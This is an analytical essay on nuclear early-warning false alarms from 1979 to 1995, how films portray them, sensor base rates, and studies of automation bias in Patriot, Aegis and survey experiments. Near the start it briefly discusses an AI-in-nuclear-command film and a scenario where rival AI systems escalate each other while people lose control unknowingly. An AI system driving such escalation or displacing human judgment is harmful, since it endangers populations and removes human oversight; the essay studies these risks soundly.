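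Films still prompt discussion of real nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *Film Perspective* on *A House of Dynamite* covers the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals and the introduction of AI tools into nuclear command and early warning.

Fiction did not reveal the secrets, however. Schlosser learned about conditional launch authority from documents, many of which he obtained through freedom of information requests. One document listed at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Novels and films had made people curious about such things decades earlier, but people could not learn from them which fears were justified.

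### A film about the duller danger

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released a short film called *Artificial Escalation*. In it, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders face a crisis after their countries' nuclear command systems have adopted AI. No computer goes rogue, but events move faster than the commanders expected, and they have little time to work out what is happening. The institute argues that commanders with only a moment to think are more likely to trust a computer's judgment than to question it.

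*'Artificial Escalation'*, an opinion piece about the film in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adds that the film's two powers, the United States and China, had adopted AI to give commanders better intelligence and more time. It says that stories about losing control of AI usually involve a rogue machine or a malicious user, and describes a third route as the most realistic, in which people willingly hand over control while believing they still have it. The piece also warns that rival AI systems could push each other to extremes that nobody predicted, as competing trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

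This largely answers Keating's complaint that films neglect the ways AI could mislead the people who decide, but the film's realism has limits. In its background notes, the institute refers to a real American programme for networking military sensors, but it also assumes that China has given up its policy of not using nuclear weapons first and keeps its weapons ready to launch at very short notice. Those assumptions make the crisis far more dangerous before any software goes wrong. The institute also wants to keep AI out of critical nuclear functions and made the film to support that view. The film can make the argument easier to follow, but it can't test the argument because its disaster is scripted.

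### Accident stories and rogue machines

A more cautious defence of the genre covers stories about accidents but not those about rogue machines. The Coda Story article comes close to this position. It takes the fake data in *WarGames* seriously, but also reports RAND analyst Edward Geist's view that science fiction made Skynet seem likelier and closer than it is.

Two essays on a University of Southern California website are similarly divided. *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)* finds a pointed criticism of automation in Lumet's film. The computers act too quickly for people to check them, and the crews, trained never to depart from orders, become an extension of the faulty equipment. *Colossus* is much harsher about its subject, calling that film's critique so implausible as to be "disarmingly ineffectual" and noting that the scientists who built the computer are neither punished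 nor blamed.

The division is helpful but too simple. The plot of *Fail-Safe* depends on a machine that SAC did not have, and the war in *Dr. Strangelove* starts only because of a madman. *WarGames* belongs partly in each group. The rogue-machine stories also show a mistake that real governments could make. In *Colossus*, people give a computer control of the nuclear arsenal because they trust it more than themselves, and they do so in the opening sequence, before the machine has shown any will of its own.

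## False alarms and the software that caused them

Both sides of the dispute over the films cite the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Critics of the films expect to find ordinary faults with several causes and no machine pursuing its own aims, while defenders expect to find events close to the plots. Declassified memos, a Senate report and two reviews by congressional auditors are detailed enough to check both expectations.

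Four command posts received missile warnings at the time: NORAD's in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command's in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, describes three levels of conference call between the posts. Duty officers held a missile display conference to examine ambiguous data. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and could start measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, and nobody had ever convened one.

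### Test data on live screens

Early on 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing a new computer system, 427M. The test included a simulated Soviet attack, and the missiles appeared on the screens NORAD used for real warnings. The other command posts received the same picture.

Many accounts, including *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), blame a technician who put a training tape into a NORAD computer. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) calls that story a distortion. It says the simulation was running on the 427M computers as part of a test, and its output somehow crossed to the regular warning display. *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, by Smith, a military public affairs writer, adds that the testers had planned to use an off-line backup but ran the scenario on the operational system.

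Nobody established exactly how this happened. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators had failed to reproduce the fault in four months. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD officers had already recognized the danger of testing on the live system and asked for a separate computer, but their superiors refused for lack of funds.

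The screens showed about 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, but the sensors had detected none of them. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained this in a memo to President Carter. Colonel William Odom forwarded the memo to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, whom he served as military assistant (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Brown wrote that the warning satellites were working normally and had reported no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

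Officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon noticed the discrepancy within a minute, because they received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. The inconsistencies began to emerge at NORAD after about a minute.

Accounts differ on how long the alarm lasted. Brown wrote that officers on the threat assessment conference had judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD concluded eight minutes after the test data appeared that no attack was under way, and that the data ran for three minutes. The figures probably differ because the officers on the call reached their conclusion before NORAD issued its formal assessment. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but this contradicts both accounts.

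NORAD launched ten fighters to intercept bombers. The aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president. Sources disagree about whether the nuclear forces responded. Wright says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, while Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, but his account was secret, written within two weeks of the event, and addressed to a president who could check it. Bomber crews did go to their planes in two alarms the following June, so later writers may have merged the events.

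Brown also told Carter that a repeat was no longer possible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data passed as real on two consecutive days in March 1980. On the first day, a computer at a new radar site matched a simulated target to a real one. On the second, a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted. Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice and was on an open voice line, which made the error easier to recognise but didn't prevent it.

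### Random twos

The alarms of 1980 came instead from a faulty computer chip. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. These messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The chip was in a multiplexer, a small computer that put the messages together, and it began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random, so different command posts received different numbers.

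NORAD's own screens got their information by another route and never showed the false missiles. Its staff also had no display of what they were sending out.

The first alarm, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter, reports that a display at the Strategic Air Command briefly showed 2,020 missiles. Nobody ordered an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

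On 3 June, at about 2:26 in the morning, the same command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes the duty officer had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, a precaution the command took even when it knew the data was ambiguous. Its staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Six minutes after the first false display, the command's screens in Nebraska showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

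Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the displays differed from post to post. The Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically set off other precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack.

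NORAD then installed what Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, calls a "software trap", a program change meant to recognise the error if it recurred. Its engineers also ran the computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. They reproduced it on the afternoon of 6 June. The trap did not identify the error immediately, the false numbers went out to the command posts, and bomber crews started their engines again. The Strategic Air Command ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

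Bomber crews started their engines a second time because NORAD was trying to diagnose the first false alarm on a system still connected to the bomber force. Testing on a live system had also caused the November 1979 false alarm, and NORAD still had nowhere else to test.

Engineers ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins and concluded that the chip itself was to blame, but they were never quite certain. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

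The best-known anecdote about these alarms may also date from June 1980. Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski and later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 supports Kimball's date, because the faulty chip produced twos and zeros. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November, so he or Brzezinski may have combined two memories.

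### Alarms that began with a real object

In the November and June alarms, the computers produced false warnings even though the sensors were working correctly. False alarms can also occur when a sensor detects something real and people or software misidentify it. In 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Odom on a conference call. Later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The radar was at Mount Hebo, Oregon, and the predicted impact point was in the sea 150 nautical miles off that state. The duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have included Brzezinski and Brown, but decided against it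 because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He noted that the White House switchboard could have reached the president at once. The president would have had only the same uncertain data, and nobody could have made a confident decision from it.

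Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm to a rocket body in a low orbit that was about to fall back to Earth. But two days after the event, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported that investigators now thought a falling object was less likely, and that the software should have been able to tell one from a missile. He thought the cause might never be known. Another radar had made a similar mistake a few weeks earlier, which officers traced to a falling space object. Both warnings were issued with high confidence, so the stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were true.

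Satellite and radar data were harder to interpret in March 1980, when Soviet submarine forces fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of their training. From the early flight of one missile, the computers calculated a range of possible landing points that included the United States. Officers held a threat assessment conference until they could determine where the missile was headed.

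Russian radar crews faced the same difficulty in January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Early in its flight, the rocket resembled a missile launched from an American submarine. By most accounts the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated his nuclear briefcase, and it took several minutes to become clear that the rocket wasn't heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. Analysts still disagree about how seriously the Russian leadership took the alert.

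### What a second sensor adds

American officers dismissed the false alarms largely by checking one source against another, which is the purpose of dual phenomenology. A simple calculation shows how much a second source can add.

The chance that an alert is real depends on the sensor's accuracy and also on how rare attacks are, which statisticians call the base rate. In symbols,

P(attack | alert) = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts).

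Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack occurs once in 1,000 years and that a sensor detects it 99 times out of 100. Suppose also that the sensor produces 100 false indications a year that look threatening enough to need evaluation. Hart and Goldwater counted nearly that many missile display conferences about possible threats to North America, 147 in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 98 a year. They also counted 3,703 routine ones. Over 1,000 years the sensor would produce about one true alert and 100,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alert was real would be about 1 in 100,000.

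If a second sensor that works on different physics also detected 99 per cent of real attacks, but matched only one in every 10,000 of the first sensor's false alerts, ten of the 100,000 false alerts would remain. An alert confirmed by both sensors would then have about a 9 per cent chance of being real. That is roughly 9,000 times higher than before, but the alert would still probably be false. If the second sensor matched only one in a million false alerts, the chance would be about 91 per cent.

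These figures assume that the two sensors fail independently, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. That assumption fails if one processor handles both sets of data, because a single fault can then make the satellites and the radars seem to agree. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that random computer and communications failures might produce false information two or three times a year. If there are two such failures a year and, in the worst case, each one imitates both sensors, the processor adds 2,000 false alerts over the 1,000 years.

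| Source of the alert | True alerts in 1,000 years | False alerts in 1,000 years | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Two independent sensors | 0.98 | 10 | About 1 in 11 |
| Two sensors with a shared processor that fails twice a year | 0.98 | 2,010 | About 1 in 2,000 |

Better sensors would hardly help in the last case, because the processor now causes almost all the false alerts. Even if the second sensor never gave a false reading, the chance that an alert was real would still be about 1 in 2,000.

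The simulation of November 1979 came close to this worst case. The exercise was supposed to be realistic, and Smith writes that it included artificial launch messages from both radars and satellites. Anyone who looked only at NORAD's main display would therefore have seen apparent reports of the same attack from two kinds of sensor. The officers discovered that the attack was not real by looking at data that had not passed through the computer behind that display.

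This protection had gaps. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four command posts, but the other sensors reported only to NORAD. These included the large northern radars that would have been the first to detect land-based Soviet missiles. In a land-based attack, staff in Nebraska and at the Pentagon could have checked the satellite data themselves, but they depended on NORAD's computers for data from the northern radars.

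A second sensor is also less useful when the object is real. The Norwegian rocket gave off heat and reflected radar, so agreement between heat and radar sensors would have confirmed a launch but not shown who launched the rocket or why.

### Why the software was so easy to fool

The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, investigated the NORAD computers several times. It traced their problems to decisions officials had made years before the false alarms.

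NORAD began planning 427M in 1966 to replace its original computers. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered it to use the same standard machines as the rest of the military's worldwide command network. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes these machines as unsuitable because they were not designed for real-time work, in which a computer must respond to data as it arrives. Programmers had to write complicated extra software to compensate, which cost NORAD nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software budget. The machines also had so little capacity that NORAD postponed 49 requirements of the warning system.

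Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared the work, and only one of the offices was at NORAD. By 1981 the system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, and it was five years late.

GAO attributed the false alarms to mistakes in procedure and weak software checks on outgoing warnings, and did not claim that the unsuitable computers had caused them. In June 1980, nothing compared the message leaving the multiplexer with the data that had gone in, so zeros could become twos without setting off an error alarm at NORAD. Communications engineers had a standard remedy, the cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message changed on the way.

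After the June alarms, NORAD added this check, along with programs that traced each message through its preparation and a display of what it was sending. It also changed the line-test messages so that they no longer resembled attack reports with the numbers left at zero. The last change was perhaps the most useful, because a random error cannot produce a false missile count in a message that has no space for one. The Strategic Air Command began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

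Hart and Goldwater partly blamed federal purchasing rules for the outdated equipment. They complained that NORAD had to buy warning computers under the same procedures as computers for payroll and leave records, and that equipment was usually obsolete before anyone used it. GAO disagreed, finding that the purchasing phase of 427M took a normal 34 months and that the delays came afterwards, when the contractors tried to make the system work. GAO had the better evidence on 427M, since it compared the system's schedule with a typical one stage by stage. The senators' complaint may still have been fair for later replacements.

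Four years later, in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, the head of GAO, Bowsher (1985), told Congress that the causes had been "a malfunction of a 46 cent hardware chip and lax test procedures", and that the repairs had cost more than $16 million. GAO's 1981 report shows that the $16 million, which writers like to compare with the price of the chip, paid for a separate test centre with its own copy of the computer system, not for a replacement chip. NORAD had asked for this kind of facility before the first alarm.

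Many problems remained in 1985. The software was very difficult to change because it did not keep its functions separate, so altering one part could affect another. The command posts' computers did not all process data the same way, so two of them could reach different assessments from the same sensor readings. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980 and had since resolved about half of the differences. The date for replacing the computers had slipped from 1987 to 1992 at the earliest. Bowsher added that false events were still occurring.

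GAO thought that better procedures could have prevented the November and June false alarms. But it expected radars to keep misreading unusual objects, because nobody could build a system that allowed for every exception.

### How near they came to war

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war in June 1980. In their view, the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly evaluated the machines' errors. Starting the bombers' engines only made it easier for them to escape an attack. Sending them to their targets would have required many further steps by senior civilian and military leaders. None of the alarms led to a missile attack conference, so none led to a formal discussion of retaliation with the president.

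Brown's memos can support either side. He found the system's handling of the November 1979 error broadly reassuring. After the three alarms of 1980, he told Carter that they had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". But in the same memo he trusted the people involved and was confident that the safeguards would prevent any offensive action based on false information. He also recommended fixing the problem with as little publicity as possible.

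GAO was harsher. Its 1981 report claims that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and Bowsher said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither document explains what the next step towards war would have been. Soviet complaints give the claim about a crisis some support. On 14 November 1979 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom wrote in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* that the letter looked like the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the United States could hardly blame Moscow for worrying. He wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials' complacency about them disturbed him.

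In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, which could then appear to confirm the original false warning. An official would not assure them that this couldn't happen, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

Scott Sagan has made the most careful case for concern. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the same errors could have had worse results if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if relations had been tense enough to make officers expect an attack. In the illustrative calculation, if the assumed chance of an attack rises from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10, as it might in a severe crisis, the chance that an alert from two independent sensors is real rises from 9 per cent to 91 per cent. A reasonable officer would then be much readier to believe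 the same sensors. With the faulty shared processor, the true figure would be only about 5 per cent, and the officer might not know about the fault.

Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite problem of whether staff could have recognised a real attack that followed a stream of errors. Their interviews left an impression of confusion at the command posts after officers had decided that the data was false. Brown shared their concern and was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one.

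The senators' conclusion is convincing for the events they studied. The officers had good reasons early on to reject the warnings. However, all of these alarms occurred when nobody expected a war, and the false data in November and June contained obvious contradictions, so the officers' success is little evidence of how a well-timed error would be handled in a crisis. How reliably people overrule a machine is a separate question, usually illustrated by Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a satellite warning in 1983. The margin was also narrower in time than in procedure. In November 1979 the officers needed six to eight minutes to formally dismiss the attack, and on Blair's timeline a president joins the conference between the fourth and ninth minutes.

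### The events beside the films

| Event | Source of the false warning | Closest story | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | One radar, cause disputed | *A House of Dynamite* (2025) | The event |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | *WarGames* (1983) | The event |
| NORAD, May and June 1980 | A faulty chip | *Fail-Safe* (1962, 1964) | The story |
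| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | A research rocket taken for a missile | *A House of Dynamite* (2025) | The event |

*WarGames* is the closest match to the November alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation says the alarm inspired the film, and Gizmodo quotes the historian Michael Warner's view that the film adapted the incident. In both, officers at NORAD see a simulated Soviet attack on their working screens and recognize it as false because no outside source confirms it. The film adds a computer that can launch missiles by itself. It also has a teenager start the simulation from outside, whereas NORAD's own staff were running the real one.

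*Fail-Safe* came out 18 years before its nearest real equivalent, the NORAD false alarm of June 1980. In both, a small part failed at headquarters and sent out a correctly formatted message. The novel was right about the type of fault and the involvement of bombers. But the real message was a warning, not an order to attack. Bomber crews started their engines in response, and somebody else would still have had to decide whether to order them to bomb Moscow.

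None of the alarms resembles *Colossus* or the *Terminator* films. The machines had no aims and no control over weapons, and the only obstacle to correcting their errors was badly organised software. None resembles *Dr. Strangelove* either, because nobody tried to start a war. On this evidence, the critics are right about motives. They are less persuasive when they group *WarGames* with *Terminator 2*, because the film's central error had really happened four years before its release.

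Mount Hebo and the Norwegian rocket both involved what seemed to be a single missile, as *A House of Dynamite* does, but in the film the danger is that officers will doubt a real warning. At Mount Hebo one radar reported a missile, no other sensor confirmed it, and the duty officer was right to hold back. In the film the satellites have missed the launch, but the missile keeps coming. An officer who had learned from 1979 to distrust a warning that a second type of sensor hadn't confirmed would have good reason to doubt this one, and would lose several of the 18 minutes by doing so.

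## Whether a person would overrule the screen

In several of the stories, a sensible person makes up for a faulty machine. In *WarGames*, the computer's inventor talks a general out of a counterattack, and in *A House of Dynamite*, a deputy adviser argues for waiting. The officers who dismissed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 behaved much like these characters. But people can also trust a machine that is wrong (automation bias) or reject one that is right (algorithm aversion), and military crews have killed people after misjudging information from their equipment.

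### Petrov's five missiles

The best-known example of a person overruling the screen is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker from which the Soviet Union monitored its Oko early-warning satellites. Tensions were high. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Then the satellites indicated that five missiles were rising from American launch fields.

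They had detected sunlight. American warning satellites look down at the Earth, but Soviet designers aimed theirs at the edge of the planet so that a missile five or ten miles up would stand out against black space. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, explains that this slanting view was supposed to reduce false alarms, because light reflected from clouds or snow must pass through a lot of air before reaching the satellite. But that night the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflection from high clouds. The system had been operating only since the previous year, and Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment. A computer program should have filtered out the reflections but failed to, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

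According to Shipler (2022), Petrov doubted the warning because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles and because the ground radars had detected nothing. He put the odds at 50-50, had "a funny feeling" in his gut, and decided that the alarm was false. In a press account in the National Security Archive, he said that if he had told his superiors that missiles were coming, "nobody would have said a word against it".

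Petrov's better reason came from his training. The Soviet military had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, so five missiles looked like a false alarm. But it was luck that the system showed so few. Forden writes that if the sunlight had registered as hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake. Petrov would then have seen exactly the attack he had been trained to expect. An officer following the same rule would dismiss the single missile in *A House of Dynamite*, even though that missile is real.

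The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. A ground radar can't detect a distant missile until the missile rises above the horizon. Soviet radars would have detected nothing in the first minutes of a real attack from North America.

Even so, Petrov's 50-50 estimate that the alarm was real was probably too high. Suppose the chance of a real attack had risen to one in ten per year, and the satellites were certain to detect one and produced only one convincing false alarm a year. Any given alarm would then have about a one in eleven chance of being real, before taking into account the number of missiles reported.

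Even if the alarm was as likely to be real as false, wrongly dismissing it was arguably safer than wrongly confirming it. Radars would have picked up real warheads later in their flight, leaving Soviet leaders less time to respond, but not necessarily none. If Petrov had confirmed a false alarm, they might have had only minutes to discover his error.

How much depended on Petrov is uncertain. An encyclopaedia article reposted on RallyPoint, a networking site for American service members, cites a 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that nuclear retaliation requires several sources to confirm an attack. The mission had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring, but Forden also suggests that Soviet commanders may not have wanted to start a war based on data from a new system.

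Podvig (2002), however, writes in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the shortage of time forces assessment and decision procedures to be "almost automatic", and that there may be little or no time even to recognise an error. A rule that requires confirmation from a second source helps only if the people involved can wait for that confirmation. Petrov certainly kept a false alarm from going further up the chain of command, but nobody can show that he prevented a war.

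Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, argues that another officer might well have trusted the satellites that night. The historical record can't settle this, because it is too short. Officers correctly dismissed at least six serious false alarms between 1979 and 1995: the Mount Hebo and NORAD alarms of 1979, the two in June 1980, Petrov's, and the Norwegian research rocket. If a person wrongly believes a false alarm with probability *p*, and each alarm is independent of the others, the chance of six correct dismissals in a row is

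(1 − *p*)⁶.

People who were fooled one time in ten would judge all six alarms correctly 53 per cent of the time, and people who were fooled four times in ten would do so about 5 per cent of the time. The record therefore makes a very high failure rate unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the rate is closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. That difference matters a great deal because a single failure could start a nuclear war. The sample is also biased towards success, because few people might have survived to record an alarm that led to nuclear war.

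Petrov's treatment afterwards gave other officers little encouragement. RFE/RL reports that his superiors questioned him intensely, praised him and promised him a reward that never came. They later reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him. Petrov said that the bugs in the warning system had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. The RallyPoint article says instead that, by his own account, he was neither rewarded nor punished.

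The Soviet Union tried to fix the equipment. According to Forden, it apparently launched a new group of satellites into a different orbit to see the American missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one satellite would always have a glare-free view. This gave later duty officers something more dependable than gut feeling.

### Crews with little time to decide

In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Patriot tracks objects in the sky and classifies them as friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft or missiles, and it can do most of this without human help. In these accidents, its automated tracking and identification failed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The Army's habit of relying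 on the system's automated settings made the error more dangerous. Kania blames naive trust in the system and poor preparation of its operators.

The Patriot crews were in a worse position than Petrov. He had been told what an American attack would look like, and the satellites' report did not match. A crew that sees a missile symbol coming towards it has no similar reason to doubt it, since shooting down missiles is its job. If the symbol is correct, hesitating could also get the crew killed.

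In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 civilians. Writers often group this with the Patriot accidents, but they disagree about whether the ship's Aegis combat system identified the airliner correctly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified it as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of its own wrong judgment. On this account, the accident is a case of algorithm aversion. Kania writes that Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to object. An article on Lawfare also blames automation bias, and says that Aegis labelled the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter.

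All three accounts mention the *Vincennes* only briefly, in support of a larger argument. They may conflict partly because they treat the output of a complicated system as one thing. In Lawfare's version, the icon was wrong, but other data contradicted it, including the fact that a fighter is about half the size of an airliner. A crew could trust one part of the display and ignore another. Either way, people had information that should have stopped them, and they fired anyway. The case undermines the idea that adding a person is enough, but it's a poor example of how people err until writers agree on what the system showed.

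A more recent accident shows how slowly a crew can correct a mistake. On 22 December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile. Navy investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to The Washington Times (2025).

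The carrier strike group's lawyer was one of the first people in the group to notice that something was wrong, after seeing friendly markings on tracks that had previously appeared as missiles. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the officer supervising the battle gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. On Blair's timeline for a nuclear attack, five minutes could be more than half the time the president has to decide.

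### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Experiments can show how often people make these mistakes. Accidents can't, because nobody counts the times a crew handled a wrong label correctly. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Five have nuclear weapons (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), and the others were Sweden, Japan, Australia and South Korea. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

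Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, some features were hidden, and participants had ten seconds per picture in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones.

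After each answer, participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, except in some rounds when they received none. The survey described the adviser either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still in training. Participants could then keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Their response to the algorithm depended on their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience using it. Those with the least background switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

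Other influences were about as large. People who got all five practice pictures right changed their answers on the algorithm's advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Participants followed a human more readily than an algorithm when the adviser had been extensively tested, but preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in training.

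These figures measure influence more than error. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Somebody who is practically guessing should listen to a well-tested adviser, so switching is often sensible. Also, only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the behaviour of the most knowledgeable people is hard to estimate.

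Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

To measure mistakes as well as switching, they looked at the easier rounds in which the advice came from an algorithm. Participants in those rounds could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

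| Measure | Comparable public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 9.0% (143 rounds) | 3.9% (20 rounds) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 45.1% (718 rounds) | 44.4% (229 rounds) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when it was given | 18.2% | 8.3% |

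The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the algorithm was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The bottom row is more informative because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background in AI. On that measure too, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the algorithm. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, do not overlap.

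Practice scores did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice, so the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft may not explain the difference. On balance, the cadets also disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5 per cent) as for one still in training (4.6 per cent), and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

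Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the well-tested adviser should have been right no more often than the other. It's reasonable to pay more attention to an adviser that somebody has tested. The result shows that cadets respond to a description of a system's reliability, but not that they can tell a reliable system from an unreliable one by using it, as a warning officer might have to.

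The figures for rejecting correct advice should be read with even more caution. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They say they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but they appear to have included almost every easier round with advice from an algorithm. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 519 rounds, compared with 516 in the analysis.

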